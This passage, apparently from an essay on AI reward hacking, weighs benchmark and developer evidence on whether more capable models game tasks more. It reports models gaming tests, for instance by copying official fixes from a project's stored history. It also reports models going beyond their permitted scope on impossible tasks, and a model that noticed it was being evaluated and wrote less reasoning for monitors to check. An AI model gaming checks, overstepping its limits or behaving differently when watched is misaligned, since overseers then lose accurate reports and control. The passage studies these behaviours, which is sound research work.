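Ability alone doesn't determine whether a model exploits a loophole. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks, more than any other model, and never used an exploit. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9 percent and used exploits in 11.8 percent of its runs.

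A defender of the general claim might suspect that the tasks were too easy to make exploits useful to the Claude models. Thaman tested this with harder variants that kept the same loopholes but roughly doubled the work an honest solution took. On these, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had both scored zero on the original tasks, used exploits 1.2 and 1.8 percent of the time. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models. So a model that uses no exploits on one set of tasks may still use them on harder ones.

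### Newer models that game less

Results from 2026 cast doubt on the general rule that "reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter," which Wang and colleagues set out to explain in their survey of reward hacking. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks for evidence of deliberate exploitation. The biggest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to fix real software. The usual exploit was to copy the official fix from the project's stored history. The table gives the share of solved tasks on which at least one successful run involved a confirmed violation.

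| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These figures seem to strongly support the strength version up to the peak and to refute it afterward. The newer models solved fewer of the tasks that allow cheating, but that doesn't fully explain the fall, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 percent on the same 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 solved. Astra had no violations on 96 tasks, so its true rate could still be nearly 4 percent, but that is far below 68 percent.

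Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the newer models are better aligned. They analyzed existing runs without controlling the conditions, and some models may have had less access than others to the stored history or the internet. If Astra could not use the loophole, its clean record is no evidence against the general claim. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise does not infer a general effect of scale from gaming rates in different models.

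However, OpenAI's own tests showed the same trend as the benchmark. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether models would go beyond their permitted scope when a task was very hard or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol.

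Anthropic reported a smaller improvement in Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026 as its most capable model yet. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the company's report, the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible programming problems, compared with 45 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20 percent and Opus 4.6 on 37.5 percent. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent).

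These reports count heavily against the idea that more capable models must game more. They count less against the strength version, which concerns stronger searches on a fixed set of objectives. Developers presumably changed the training objectives between models, and may have rewarded honest failure more or cheating less. If so, the falling rates show that better specification can reduce gaming even as models become more capable, at least for a while. That is a serious problem for the view that gaming is inevitable, but it is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that more search against the same proxy eventually does harm.

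The reply that nobody noticed the exploit is also somewhat plausible here. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than Sol did. Astra also relied less on written reasoning, which gives monitors less to check. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this awareness made Apollo's test results less informative. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Low rates of exploitation in ordinary use, on tasks where auditors already know of an open loophole, would be much harder to explain away.
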